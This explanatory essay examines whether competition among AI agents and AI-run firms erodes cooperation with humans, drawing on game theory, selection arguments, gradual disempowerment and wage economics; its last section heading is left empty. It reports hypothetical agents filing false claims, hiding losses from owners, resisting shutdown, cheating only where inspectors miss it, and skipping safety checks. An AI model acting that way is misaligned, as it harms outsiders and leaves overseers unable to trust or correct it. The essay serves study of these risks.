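# Competition among AI agents and AI-run organisations, and its effect on cooperation with humans

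## What does it mean for competition to erode cooperation with humans?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a payment card, to pursue a task over many steps with little human direction. People and companies now use agents to trade, bargain, write software and run small businesses in competition with other agents. Some researchers argue that this competition will make agents treat people worse, or will leave people with less say over the institutions they live under. That isn't obvious, because competition between human sellers often helps customers by pushing prices down, and it might do the same when the sellers are machines.

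Suppose Maria and David own separate online shops that sell the same kettles. Each has an AI agent run the shop, which includes setting prices, ordering stock and answering complaints. Both shops buy from the same wholesaler and sell to the same few thousand households. Maria is her agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for. The wholesaler and the households are outsiders, people the agent affects but does not work for.

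"Cooperation with humans" can mean at least three things in this small market. Maria wants faithful service, meaning that her agent does what she asked, gives her true figures and stops when she tells it to. The wholesaler and the customers want fair dealing. Everyone in the town also has a longer-term interest in businesses continuing to depend on people, because a business that needs workers, suppliers and customers has to bargain with them.

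An agent can provide one of these without the others. Suppose Maria tells her agent to cut costs by any means, and it gets a refund from the wholesaler by claiming that a pallet of undamaged kettles arrived broken. The agent raises Maria's profit and serves her faithfully, but it cheats her supplier. If it instead refunds every customer who complains, including those with no claim, and leaves the losses out of its weekly report, it benefits the customers but fails Maria. If both agents are honest with everybody, they might still gradually move their orders to a wholesaler that is itself an AI-run organisation (a firm whose decisions AI mostly makes), and replace the packers and the complaints desk with software. Nobody has been cheated, but the old wholesaler and the packers can no longer get better terms by threatening to leave. Researchers call the large-scale version of this "gradual disempowerment",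 a loss of human influence that builds up as institutions stop needing people.

Most AI safety work concerns whether a single system does what its developers or users intend. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that success at this would not be enough, because agents that each serve their own principal can still come into conflict when the principals want different things. They give the example of an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. The assistant does what its user wants, but restaurants hold empty tables and other diners stay at home. Once many diners have such an assistant, anyone without one struggles to get a table, so even people who dislike the practice have a reason to join in.

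### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory has a standard model of this kind of trap. Suppose that each week the two shop agents choose between promising delivery dates they can meet and falsely promising next-day delivery. If both give honest dates, each shop earns $3,000. If only one makes the false promise, it takes nearly all the orders and earns $5,000 even after refunds, while the honest shop earns nothing. If both make it, neither draws orders away from the other, refunds reduce both shops' profits, and each earns $1,000. The table gives weekly profit in thousands of dollars, with Maria's shop first.

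| | David's agent: honest dates | David's agent: false dates |
|---|---|---|
| **Maria's agent: honest dates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Maria's agent: false dates** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If David's agent is honest, Maria's shop earns 5 with false dates and 3 with honest ones. If David's agent gives false dates, her shop earns 1 with false dates and 0 with honest ones. Maria's shop earns more with false dates either way, and the same holds for David's. So if each agent maximises its own shop's profit, each shop earns 1, when both could have earned 3.

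That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no party gains by changing only its own choice. An agent that went back to honest dates by itself would drop from 1 to 0. No other cell of the table is an equilibrium, because either agent gains 2 by switching from 3, 3, and the honest agent gains 1 by switching from either of the lopsided cells.

The dilemma depends only on the order of the payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general condition as *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*, where *T* is the temptation to cheat alone, *R* the reward for joint cooperation, *P* the punishment for joint cheating and *S* the payoff of the sucker who cooperates alone. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners who can each confess or stay silent. According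 to the encyclopedia, the argument for cheating requires only that each player know its own payoffs, so an AI agent like Maria's can have reason to cheat without being hostile to David's shop or predicting what David's agent will do.

In a social dilemma, any number of parties each gain by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics*, a page from a group that studies the long-run effects of AI, describes a firm that would like to use a less dangerous pesticide. The safer product costs more, so the firm would lose business to a seller using the cheap one, and nobody would be better off. AI could worsen the problem by finding pesticides that work better and whose harms are harder to trace. In another of the page's examples, firms can treat their staff well because shoppers today mostly ignore small price differences.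 If AI tools compared every price, firms would lose that leeway.

But AI Impacts also lists reasons to doubt that the balance is bad. For example, racing for an advantage makes most sense when nobody knows who is ahead, so better information could ease an arms race. I also don't think AI would worsen the firm's pesticide problem if it made harms easier to trace.

Regulators could use the same tools to trace a harm to the firm responsible, and a firm that expects a fine has less to gain from the cheap product.

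The table also covers only a single week, whereas Maria's and David's agents meet every week. The mathematician John Nash pointed out in comments on Flood and Dresher's draft that repetition changes the game. Suppose each agent gives honest dates until the other cheats, and then cheats every week after that. Let *d* be the chance that another week follows. Staying honest has an expected total of 3/(1 − *d*), while cheating now gives 5 this week and 1 in every later week, for an expected total of 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Honesty does at least as well when *d* is at least one half (in general, when *d* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)). A lasting rivalry can therefore support honesty that a brief one would not, provided that each agent can see what the other did.

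People can also refuse to deal, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers versions of the game with this option. Suppose Maria's agent and the wholesaler face the same payoffs as before, except that each earns 2 if either walks away. Mutual cheating is no longer an equilibrium, because a side that expects to be cheated earns 2 by walking away and only 1 by cheating back. Honest trade still isn't guaranteed, because if both sides refuse to trade, neither can do better by changing its choice alone. But the wholesaler can now reduce the shop's earnings from 3 to 2 by refusing to deal. She loses that leverage if the agent can get equally good kettles from an AI-run supplier, so fair dealing may depend on the agent continuing to need her.

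The payoff table leaves out the customers. If "honest dates" were replaced with "high price" and "false dates" with "low price", and every number stayed the same, the two agents would face the same dilemma as before, but households would get cheap kettles. Cooperation between agents is therefore different from cooperation with humans, and can work against it. How competition affects customers depends largely on what wins the sale. Customers can see a price before they pay, but they discover a false delivery date only afterwards.

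### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort failures among AI agents by asking whether people want the agents to cooperate, and whether the agents share a goal.

Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that have the same goal. Researchers demonstrated it with two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model. They trained one copy on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian rules, which they took to require pulling left. The two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Neither driver stood to gain from blocking the ambulance, so competition did not cause these failures.

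Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ but overlap. In the broad sense used here, it includes any outcome that could have been better for at least one party without being worse for another. Both a war and the example of the two shops giving false delivery dates count. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, at somebody else's expense. The standard example is rival firms keeping prices high. The threat that kept the shops honest about delivery dates in the repeated game could also keep the price of kettles high.

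Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, which more capable agents may make worse because the agents' goals are at odds with what people want. But their scheme describes relations among agents and does not show which people get hurt. If the kettle shops come into conflict, Maria might lose her profit, the customers might not get their deliveries, or both.

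### How to tell whether competition is to blame

An agent that cheats in a competitive market might also cheat when it has no rivals. Hammond and colleagues exclude from their survey any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. By the same reasoning, a study can attribute an agent's behaviour to competition only if it compares the same agent with and without rivals, or under weaker and stronger rivalry.

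Suppose Maria's agent gives false dates to 30 in every 100 customers, and we run the same weeks again with David's shop closed. If 29 in 100 still get false dates, competition explains almost none of the problem, and the cause probably lies in the agent's training or instructions. If the figure falls to 10, competition may well be a cause. If it rises, competition had been reducing the number of false dates.

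Even this comparison could confuse the effect of competition with the effect of income. Closing David's shop sends his customers to Maria, and an agent with plenty of money coming in may have less reason to cheat than one near bankruptcy. A better experiment would also halve the number of customers, so that the lone shop earns as little as the competing one. If the instructions change from "earn more than the other shop" to "earn as much as you can" when David's shop closes, the experimenter cannot separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the number of shops. Researchers can control these factors in simulated vending businesses, for example.

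Competition can also erode cooperation without changing how any one agent behaves. If owners copy the agent that earned most and discard the other, cheating spreads whenever it earns more. This is selection pressure, the tendency of a trait to spread because it helps agents or firms grow, be copied or survive. Hammond and colleagues distinguish it from competitive pressure, which can exist even where nothing adapts. A test for selection has to follow a population over several rounds of copying and compare it with one in which copying does not depend on success. Testing whether selection reduces dependence on people is even harder, because nobody can rerun an economy without the AI-run firms.

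### How far AI agents already act in markets

AI agents that buy things for people are now available to the public, but they account for very little trade. Stripe, a payment processor, recorded about $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday of 2026, according to Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026). It handled $40 billion in total payments over the same days a year earlier, so the agents' share was around 0.05%. International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026) puts autonomous agents at under 1% of transactions.

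Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to American shopping sites rose 91% in a year, but it counts people who click on a link from an AI service and then decide for themselves. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) does count orders that agents complete, and reports 197 times as many on the company's own network as in the 2025 peak season. The increase is that large mainly because the starting point was close to zero, and Stripe's head of economic research called agent purchasing "a three-month-old technology".

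AI shopping agents are also not very good at the job yet. Visa asked 22 of them to shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion (Wahba, 2026, *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*). Many agents misread what the shopper wanted or failed to ask. They failed to serve the shopper faithfully, but competition isn't needed to explain why.

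People still have several human checks on AI agents, meaning points at which a person can see, approve, stop or penalise what an agent does. Wahba describes an OpenAI payment tool that lets agents spend only within limits the customer sets, and cites a figure of 23% for the share of adults who trust AI to handle transactions for them. Retailers disagree about how much access to give agents, and Amazon blocks those from outside companies, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026).

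Outside shopping, Hammond and colleagues noted in early 2025 that groups of AI agents were already trading million-dollar assets and recommending actions to military commanders, though such uses were rare. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced their survey, added that most of the dynamics the survey describes had not yet emerged. The shopping figures from late 2026 cover agents that buy, but not shops like Maria's and David's, where agents sell. Most of the evidence on rivalry between such shops comes from simulations.

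## Does selection favour AI agents that serve people less?

If shop owners keep copying whichever agent earned the most, cheating can spread even if no owner asks for it. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that this process will shape AI as a whole, and that the most influential agents will have no motive to cooperate with people.

He starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out. None of them mentions genes or living things.

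Selection requires individuals in a population to differ (variation). Hendrycks expects many AI agents rather than one, because companies, armies and private users want agents suited to different jobs. Later individuals must also resemble earlier ones (retention), as happens when developers adapt an old model, reuse its training data or imitate a rival's design. Finally, some variants must spread faster than others (differential fitness), which happens when buyers prefer agents that are cheaper or more accurate.

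Ordinary products such as kettles also meet these conditions, so we can't tell from the conditions alone which traits will win. Hendrycks adds that natural selection tends to favour selfishness, by which he means behaviour that helps something spread, often at the expense of others. Such behaviour doesn't require any intent to harm. For example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a cow is likely to eat both.

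Hendrycks describes several ways in which selection could favour selfish agents. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has every option that an agent with the rule "never break the law" has, and more. An agent that is hard to switch off will outlast one that is easy to switch off. An agent that only seems useful can sell as well as a useful one if buyers can't tell them apart. He concludes that careful developers can't solve the problem alone, because less careful developers will build agents that outcompete theirs.

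The extra options help only if the agent is good at judging when it can get away with them. An agent that often misjudges this will pay fines and lose customers, and may earn less than an honest one. So the argument depends heavily on how often people catch cheating and what they do about it.

### Why kinship and reciprocity might not protect people

Natural selection has also produced a lot of cooperation. Vampire bats feed hungry members of their group, for example, and worker ants spend their lives serving a queen. Hendrycks reviews the standard explanations for such behaviour and argues that the same mechanisms would lead AI agents to help each other rather than people.

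One explanation for cooperation is kin selection, in which a gene for helping relatives can spread because the relatives often carry the same gene. The condition for this is usually written *r* > *C*/*B*, where *r* is the relatedness of helper and recipient, *C* the cost to the helper and *B* the benefit to the recipient. (Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but this doesn't affect his point.) Since *r* is about zero between a person and an AI agent but about one between two copies of the same agent, kin selection should make AI agents favour their own copies, if it affects them at all.

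Reciprocity doesn't require kinship. In the repeated game between the two kettle shops, each agent stayed honest because the other could punish it later. Hendrycks accepts that people and AI agents could cooperate this way as long as people have something to offer. He expects that to end once AI is far more capable than any human, and compares our position then to that of ravens, with whom people rarely bother to cooperate. He argues that group selection, in which cooperative groups beat uncooperative ones, would likewise protect people only if groups that included them did better than groups made up entirely of AI.

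This part of the argument is about a future in which people have little left to trade. Today they own the shops, pay for the computers and can take a dishonest firm to court, so an agent that cheats them has something to lose. How long that lasts depends on how far AI-run firms displace people from the economy.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an earlier version of the argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He was concerned about things that make life worth living but don't help anyone reproduce, such as play, art and perhaps some kinds of conscious experience. Beings that spend resources on these things could lose ground to beings that spend everything on reproducing. Bostrom thought preventing this might take a "singleton", a single authority at the top of the world order that could change which behaviour succeeds. Both he and Hendrycks rely on small differences in growth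 compounding.

### How fast could deferring agents disappear?

Suppose that 99% of the agents in a market defer to people: they wait for approval and accept correction. Waiting costs them some business, so in each period their number grows by a factor of 1 − *c* relative to agents that don't defer. The ratio of deferring to non-deferring agents starts at 99 to 1, and after *t* periods it is

99 × (1 − *c*)^*t*.

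Deferring agents fall to half the population when this ratio reaches 1, at *t* = ln 99 / −ln(1 − *c*). That takes about 457 periods if *c* is 1% and about 90 if *c* is 5%.

Now suppose that people respond by taking their custom away from non-deferring agents or shutting some of them down, which cuts the growth of those agents by a factor of 1 − *d*. The ratio becomes

99 × ((1 − *c*)/(1 − *d*))^*t*.

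Deferring agents now gain ground whenever *d* is greater than *c*. The table shows their share of the population in four cases.

| Cost of deferring (*c*) | Penalty for not deferring (*d*) | Start | After 100 periods | After 200 | After 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 99% | 97% | 93% | 64% |
| 5% | none | 99% | 37% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 4% | 99% | 97% | 92% | 60% |
| 1% | 2% | 99% | 99.6% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

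In the first row, the decline is hard to see at first. Deferring agents lose about 0.01 percentage points of market share in the first period and still hold 93% of the market after 200 periods. By the time their share has fallen to 50%, they are losing 0.25 percentage points each period. A regulator who waited for a clear trend would have used up much of the time available to act.

Starting with fewer non-deferring agents also helps less than one might expect. If one agent in 10,000 fails to defer at first, instead of one in 100, the time until non-deferring agents make up half the population only doubles, from 457 periods to 916. This supports Hendrycks's claim that a few careless developers could matter a great deal. On the other hand, a small penalty can stop the decline. If *c* is 1% and people shut down every non-deferring agent they catch, they need to catch only slightly more than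 1 in 100 each period. But if inspectors can't tell the two kinds apart and shut down 2% of both, the penalty gives neither kind an advantage and the decline continues.

Owners can also change agents instead of removing them. *Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) models this with a form of the Price equation, which splits the change in a trait's share into selection (some agents leave more descendants than others) and transmission (descendants differ from their parents). In the shop market, developers might retrain a fraction *m* of the non-deferring agents to defer in each period. If *m* is smaller than *c*, the deferring share settles at *m*/*c*. With *c* at 1% and *m* at 0.5%, half the agents keep deferring indefinitely, even though deferring still loses business. If *m* is at least *c*, deferring agents take over.

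These calculations assume that *c* is fixed and positive, but either assumption could be wrong. Some customers may prefer an agent that asks before it spends their money, which would make *c* negative. Whether deferring puts an agent at a disadvantage depends on who chooses the agents and what they want.

### Is AI development more like breeding dogs?

So far, people have chosen which AI systems to train, release and buy. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, argue that this makes AI development closer to domestication than to evolution in the wild. They accept that AI meets Lewontin's three conditions, but point out that dogs meet them too, and many breeds are gentle and obedient because breeders selected for those traits and often killed dogs that bit people. In their view, Hendrycks shows that selection happens in this minimal sense, then draws conclusions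 that hold only for blind selection, where nobody is choosing.

They also think that AI development differs from ordinary evolution in other ways. Engineers can foresee some of the effects of a change, and they sometimes redesign a system from scratch. Companies copy one another's ideas, so a successful feature can move between product lines that have no common ancestor. This gives designers more influence over the result than a species has over its own evolution.

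Competition doesn't have to undermine that influence. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, because passengers cared about safety and regulators enforced it. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures at the airline, legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. In the growth model, this corresponds to a large *d*. But a false claim about a pallet of kettles, unlike an air disaster, may never come to light, so the comparison with aviation suits AI failures that people notice and can trace to a company. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI can fail in many more ways than a reactor or an aircraft, and that engineers understand its workings less well, but they don't think either fact makes selection blind.

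An agent might also behave well only while people are testing it. Boudry and Friederich answer that an agent would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is a good reply if the agent is plotting, but a weaker one if the agent simply has a habit of cheating where inspectors don't check. Inspectors will remove agents that cheat in plain view and miss this one, so it can spread without any plan to deceive. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry accepts that blind evolution can produce this kind of deception. He adds that deceptive agents would have to outcompete honest ones over many generations, and that developers currently retrain models that deceive people.

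Boudry wrote that essay in reply to a paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They object that farmers breed animals for traits such as milk or fur, which don't affect how easy the animals are to control, whereas developers breed AI for intelligence, which might. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, so it shows little about an agent with a bank account and a list of suppliers.

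Both sides agree that natural selection could make AI systems dangerous if the systems began to copy themselves without human supervision, which Boudry and Friederich call "going feral". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare trying to remove such systems to using antibiotics, because any method that misses a few leaves behind those best able to evade it. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which neither side has won outright.

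### What if the buyers are firms, or other AI agents?

Even if people stay in charge of breeding AI agents, they may not breed them to be fair to everyone. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", and that breeders have selected some dogs to be vicious towards people other than their owners. Maria similarly wants an agent that obeys her and reports its losses, so she favours agents that serve her faithfully. The wholesaler pays for false breakage claims, and Maria may never hear about them. If she keeps whichever agent earns most, she selects for false claims without meaning to. Darwin called this "unconscious selection", and regarded it as a middle case between deliberate breeding and natural selection.

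Suppose Maria does find out that her agent is dishonest, and switches to an honest one that earns 5% less. She can afford this if her margins are comfortable, but if margins are thin and David keeps a dishonest agent, she may go out of business. The market then selects among owners as well as agents, and the owners who remain are those who didn't ask what their agents were doing. So domestication protects outsiders least where competition is fiercest, unless customers, courts or regulators make dishonesty expensive for every shop.

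Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make the related point that many other parties choose among models after a developer has finished. A company may train its model to be docile, but platforms may then favour versions that keep users hooked, and markets may reward whoever releases first. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, with many breeders, and that variety makes it less likely that all agents will end up selfish. When the result is harmful, he blames human motives such as profit, as with cigarettes designed to be addictive. He may be right that none of this is blind evolution, but that hardly matters to those harmed, whether they are smokers with lung cancer or people cheated by an agent.

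*Evolutionary AI Control* distinguishes the score a developer gives an agent from the number of descendants the agent leaves. A developer might rank an honest agent first in its tests while most shops copy the runner-up, which earns more. Will Rinehart, cited by Boudry, claims that competition among AI companies has become a race towards better alignment, because newer models do better on alignment tests. Those scores show that developers select for good test results, but not which agents businesses keep and copy afterwards.

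The buyer might also be an AI agent. Suppose Maria's agent hires other agents to handle freight, pricing and complaints, and drops any that cost too much. Maria sees only the shop's total profit, and no human compares one freight agent with another. Boudry and Friederich define domestication by human control over reproduction. By that definition, these freight agents are at best partly domesticated, even though none has escaped.

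They would expect an intelligent agent to choose with foresight rather than blindly. That could help, because Maria's agent can read every delivery record and might spot a dishonest freight agent long before she would. But it will use that foresight to pursue whatever goal it has. Her standards will affect agents she has never heard of if she has told her agent to reject suppliers that cheat and it obeys, but not if it looks only at cost.

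### Experiments that run selection on AI agents

Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes ran an early test with language models in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (December 2024). Their agents played a donor game, in which one agent can give resources to another, who receives twice the amount given. Everyone does well if everyone gives, but each agent keeps more by giving nothing. Donors could see how a recipient had behaved earlier, so an agent that gave little could receive less later. The half of the agents with the most resources survived each generation, and new agents saw the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

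The outcome depended on the model. Groups of agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous and had the highest average scores, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. When the experimenters let agents spend resources to punish others, the Claude groups did even better, but the other two did not benefit. Results also varied between runs of the same model.

Selection for wealth didn't always produce selfish agents, even though the three models faced the same rules. But no people took part, and the agents were generous to each other. Hendrycks expects AI agents to reciprocate with each other, so the result is compatible with his view. A closer test would add an outsider who loses when the agents cooperate, and a control group in which survival is random.

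The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, applies selection to agents that write code. It picks an agent from an archive, uses a language model to produce a modified version, and tests the new version on programming problems. Agents that do well are more likely to be picked for further modification. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think such systems are moving towards evolution without human control. Boudry disagrees, because people chose the programming tests and the tests largely determine which agents reproduce.

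In the simulation Tierra, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Nobody set a goal for them, yet parasites evolved, followed by parasites that lived off the parasites. These programs were far simpler than a language model and ran only inside the simulation, but they show that software can evolve to exploit other software even when nobody chooses what survives.

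### Which traits spread during training?

Selection also happens inside a single model, before anyone buys it. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of behaviour more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring why some traits become more common during this process. The researchers checked the framework on several training set-ups. One trait that might spread is reward-seeking, in which the model works out what will score well and does that. *Physics of RL* puts forward the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

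Training on a wider variety of tasks could favour a general habit of pleasing the grader over habits that each suit only one task. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at one task. A habit that suits only that task can earn reward 1,000 times. If the attempts are spread evenly across 100 tasks, each specialised habit has only ten chances to earn reward, but the habit of pleasing the grader still has 1,000. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly suggests that training may strengthen widely useful patterns of thought because it rewards them in more situations.

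In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant by the end even when it is very rare at the start. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability of reward-seeking multiplies the variety needed by roughly the same factor. A reward-seeking agent will serve people well wherever the grader rewards good service, but it may serve them badly in cases the grader misses.

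*TAP* (2026) shows how training can make an agent less cautious. Its agents could act on a request at once or check first. Acting at once was quicker and usually harmless, but in about 10% of episodes it caused damage that checking would almost always have prevented. Training on the average reward favoured acting at once. On one of the three sets of tasks, all three models ended up breaking a safety constraint in almost every risky episode.

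Training that rewards the average result can easily favour agents that act without checking. Suppose that acting at once gains *g* in the 90% of cases that are safe and loses *L* in the other 10%. Checking scores better on average only if 0.1*L* is greater than 0.9*g*, which means that the grader must count the damage as more than nine times as bad as the delay. This can happen without competition, so an agent trained this way could rush ahead in Maria's shop even if David's rival shop had closed.

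## What happens to people when AI-run organisations compete with them for resources?

Hendrycks expects AI agents to cooperate with people only while people have something to offer. For most people, that is their work. AI-run organisations could therefore weaken that cooperation by doing the work more cheaply, even if none of their agents cheated anyone. These organisations also need land, electricity and computing power, and bidding for these resources could raise the cost of living for the people they replaced.

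### Why institutions have served people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they could not run without them. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%. Firms pay people to work, and those people influence what firms make by choosing what to buy. If AI did most of the work, less money would reach households, and firms would have less reason to make what households want.

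Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues think this need helped spread schooling and voting rights, because a country that wants skilled workers and willing soldiers has to offer them something. Even a dictator needs police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that taxed AI firms and used AI systems for policing would need less from its citizens and risk less by ignoring them.

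States that live on oil money give some idea of what could happen to people. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and describes most of their citizens as living in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia is rich and gives its citizens free schooling and health care, but they can't vote their government out, so they depend on its continued generosity. Their position resembles what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have little influence. Under absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to afford food and housing even in a rich economy.

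Culture has depended on people to spread its ideas and customs. An ideology that ruins its followers therefore tends to disappear with them, but it might survive if AI systems could spread it on their own. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a volatile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. People posted its conversations online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and unrelated models can now reproduce the persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and it was mostly people who spread it, because they found it interesting.

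People could try to use one institution to protect themselves from another, for example by having the government tax AI firms and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens would then depend on a government that no longer needed them.

Even in the account by Douglas and his co-authors, competition explains only part of this process. Firms replace staff to keep up with rivals, and countries automate their armies for the same reason. But a ruler with no foreign enemies might still prefer AI officials because they don't take bribes or form factions. People may choose AI companions because the companions are patient. Employers pay social security contributions for workers but not for software, which gives them another reason to automate. Students may avoid training for jobs they expect AI to take, which leaves fewer people able to do those jobs. Slowing competition between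 firms would not remove these other incentives.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. The criticism is fair, because mass layoffs could lead voters to restrict AI while they still can. But Kulveit and colleagues expect AI firms to spend their growing wealth on influencing voters and politicians, so the outcome may depend on how early people's losses become obvious.

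### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) tells a story about how an economy could leave people behind. Companies adopt AI management software because companies without it fall behind. Highly automated firms in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing can make deals faster with each other than with anyone else. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from firms outside it.

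People do well at first. Workers leave with generous retirement packages and shoppers get plenty of cheap goods, so courts that look for harm to consumers find no reason to act. By the time people realise that the firms are pursuing production at human expense, they rely on the firms too heavily to shut them down. The firms eventually use up or ruin the farmland, drinking water and air that people need and machines don't.

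Critch varies the details to show how little they matter. Software might replace managers before engineers, or engineers before managers. If some governments regulated the firms strictly, the firms would move to countries with looser rules, and the strict countries would relax their rules or decline. He calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that continues no matter who carries out each step, so fixing or closing a single firm would not stop it.

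The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that the story doesn't explain why the firms stop serving their owners. If each firm had an AI chief executive that did what the shareholders wanted, the firms would still automate, trade quickly and reinvest most of their profit, but the shareholders would own the proceeds. If drinking water ran short, the shareholders' AI systems could work as hard to secure it as other systems worked to secure electricity for the factories. Christiano thinks the disaster requires AI systems that fail the people they work for, and that this failure doesn't depend on competition.

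Critch replied that a board might tell its AI chief executive to act faster to keep up with rivals. The chief executive would then consult the board less and make trade-offs the board regretted. Even if every board wanted all firms to slow down, none would slow down alone. The shop agents in the example of the false delivery dates faced the same problem.

Christiano also thought that competition would reduce humans' share of wealth very slowly. Suppose that investors on average reinvest 99% of their income, while one group reinvests 95% and lives on the rest. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the group's share would have fallen by about half. If everyone earns the same return, the share falls by only about 31%, and the group ends up nearly 7,000 times richer than it began. He worried more about war and insecure property.

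The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal returns. If the group also earned a fifth less on its investments, perhaps because its agents waited for human approval, its share would fall by 88%, though the group would still become more than 1,000 times richer. Christiano's reply is therefore strong for people who own stock in firms that obey them, but it doesn't apply to a packer who owns no stock and has just lost her job.

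### Why comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage

Suppose an AI-run warehouse can pack an order for $1, including compute and electricity for its robots. It won't pay a person more than $1 for the same job. A packer who packs six orders an hour can therefore earn at most $6 an hour, or $48 in an eight-hour day. If her food and rent cost $60 a day, she can't live on her wages.

Economists sometimes answer such worries with the principle of comparative advantage, which holds that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose the packer could instead answer 12 complaints an hour, and AI answers each one for 10 cents. An hour of her packing saves the warehouse $6 of compute, while an hour of answering complaints saves $1.20. She should therefore pack, and at a wage of $5 an hour both sides gain. The principle still holds if better software halves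 the compute cost of packing, but the most she can earn then falls to $3 an hour.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes the same point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can replace people in every job. Anyone can find work by accepting a low enough wage, so having a job doesn't necessarily mean earning enough to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* draws a comparison with horses, which people still keep, mostly for enjoyment, but in far smaller numbers than before the car.

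The $1 in the example is a market price, so it reflects what the compute could earn elsewhere. If drug companies started paying more for compute, packing by machine would cost more and the packer could ask for more. The economist Pascual Restrepo builds this into a formal model. In the long run, as Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, shows, a worker with skill *s* earns at most

*A* × CEU(*s*),

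where CEU(*s*) is the compute needed to reproduce the most computationally demanding work she does, and *A* is the output that one more unit of compute produces. The result assumes that AI can do every kind of work and that the supply of compute grows without limit. Wages then stay above zero but stop rising with the economy, and labour's share of income approaches zero.

That could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^21 operations per second for all the world's computers and 10^16 to 10^18 for one human brain. Even at the lower figure, 8 billion brains would have about 80,000 times the computing power of all those computers. But AI may need far less compute than a brain does for the same job, as a calculator does for arithmetic.

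Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AI, provided compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. Suppose a representative group of workers could produce $1 million a year in a zone run like the old economy, without AI. If the same people earned only $800,000 outside, moving them into the zone would increase total output. In an efficient economy no such gain remains, so they must earn at least $1 million outside. The proof covers total pay, so some workers can still lose, and it does not hold if the zone needs land that AI firms also want.

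Wages might also rise for years before they fall. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), wages depend on a race between automation and capital accumulation. If there are always enough very complex tasks left for people, wages may rise forever. Kulveit and colleagues use these simulations to sketch a path in which wages grow at first and then collapse before AI can do everything. Rising wages today are therefore weak evidence about what happens later.

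### Competition for land and energy

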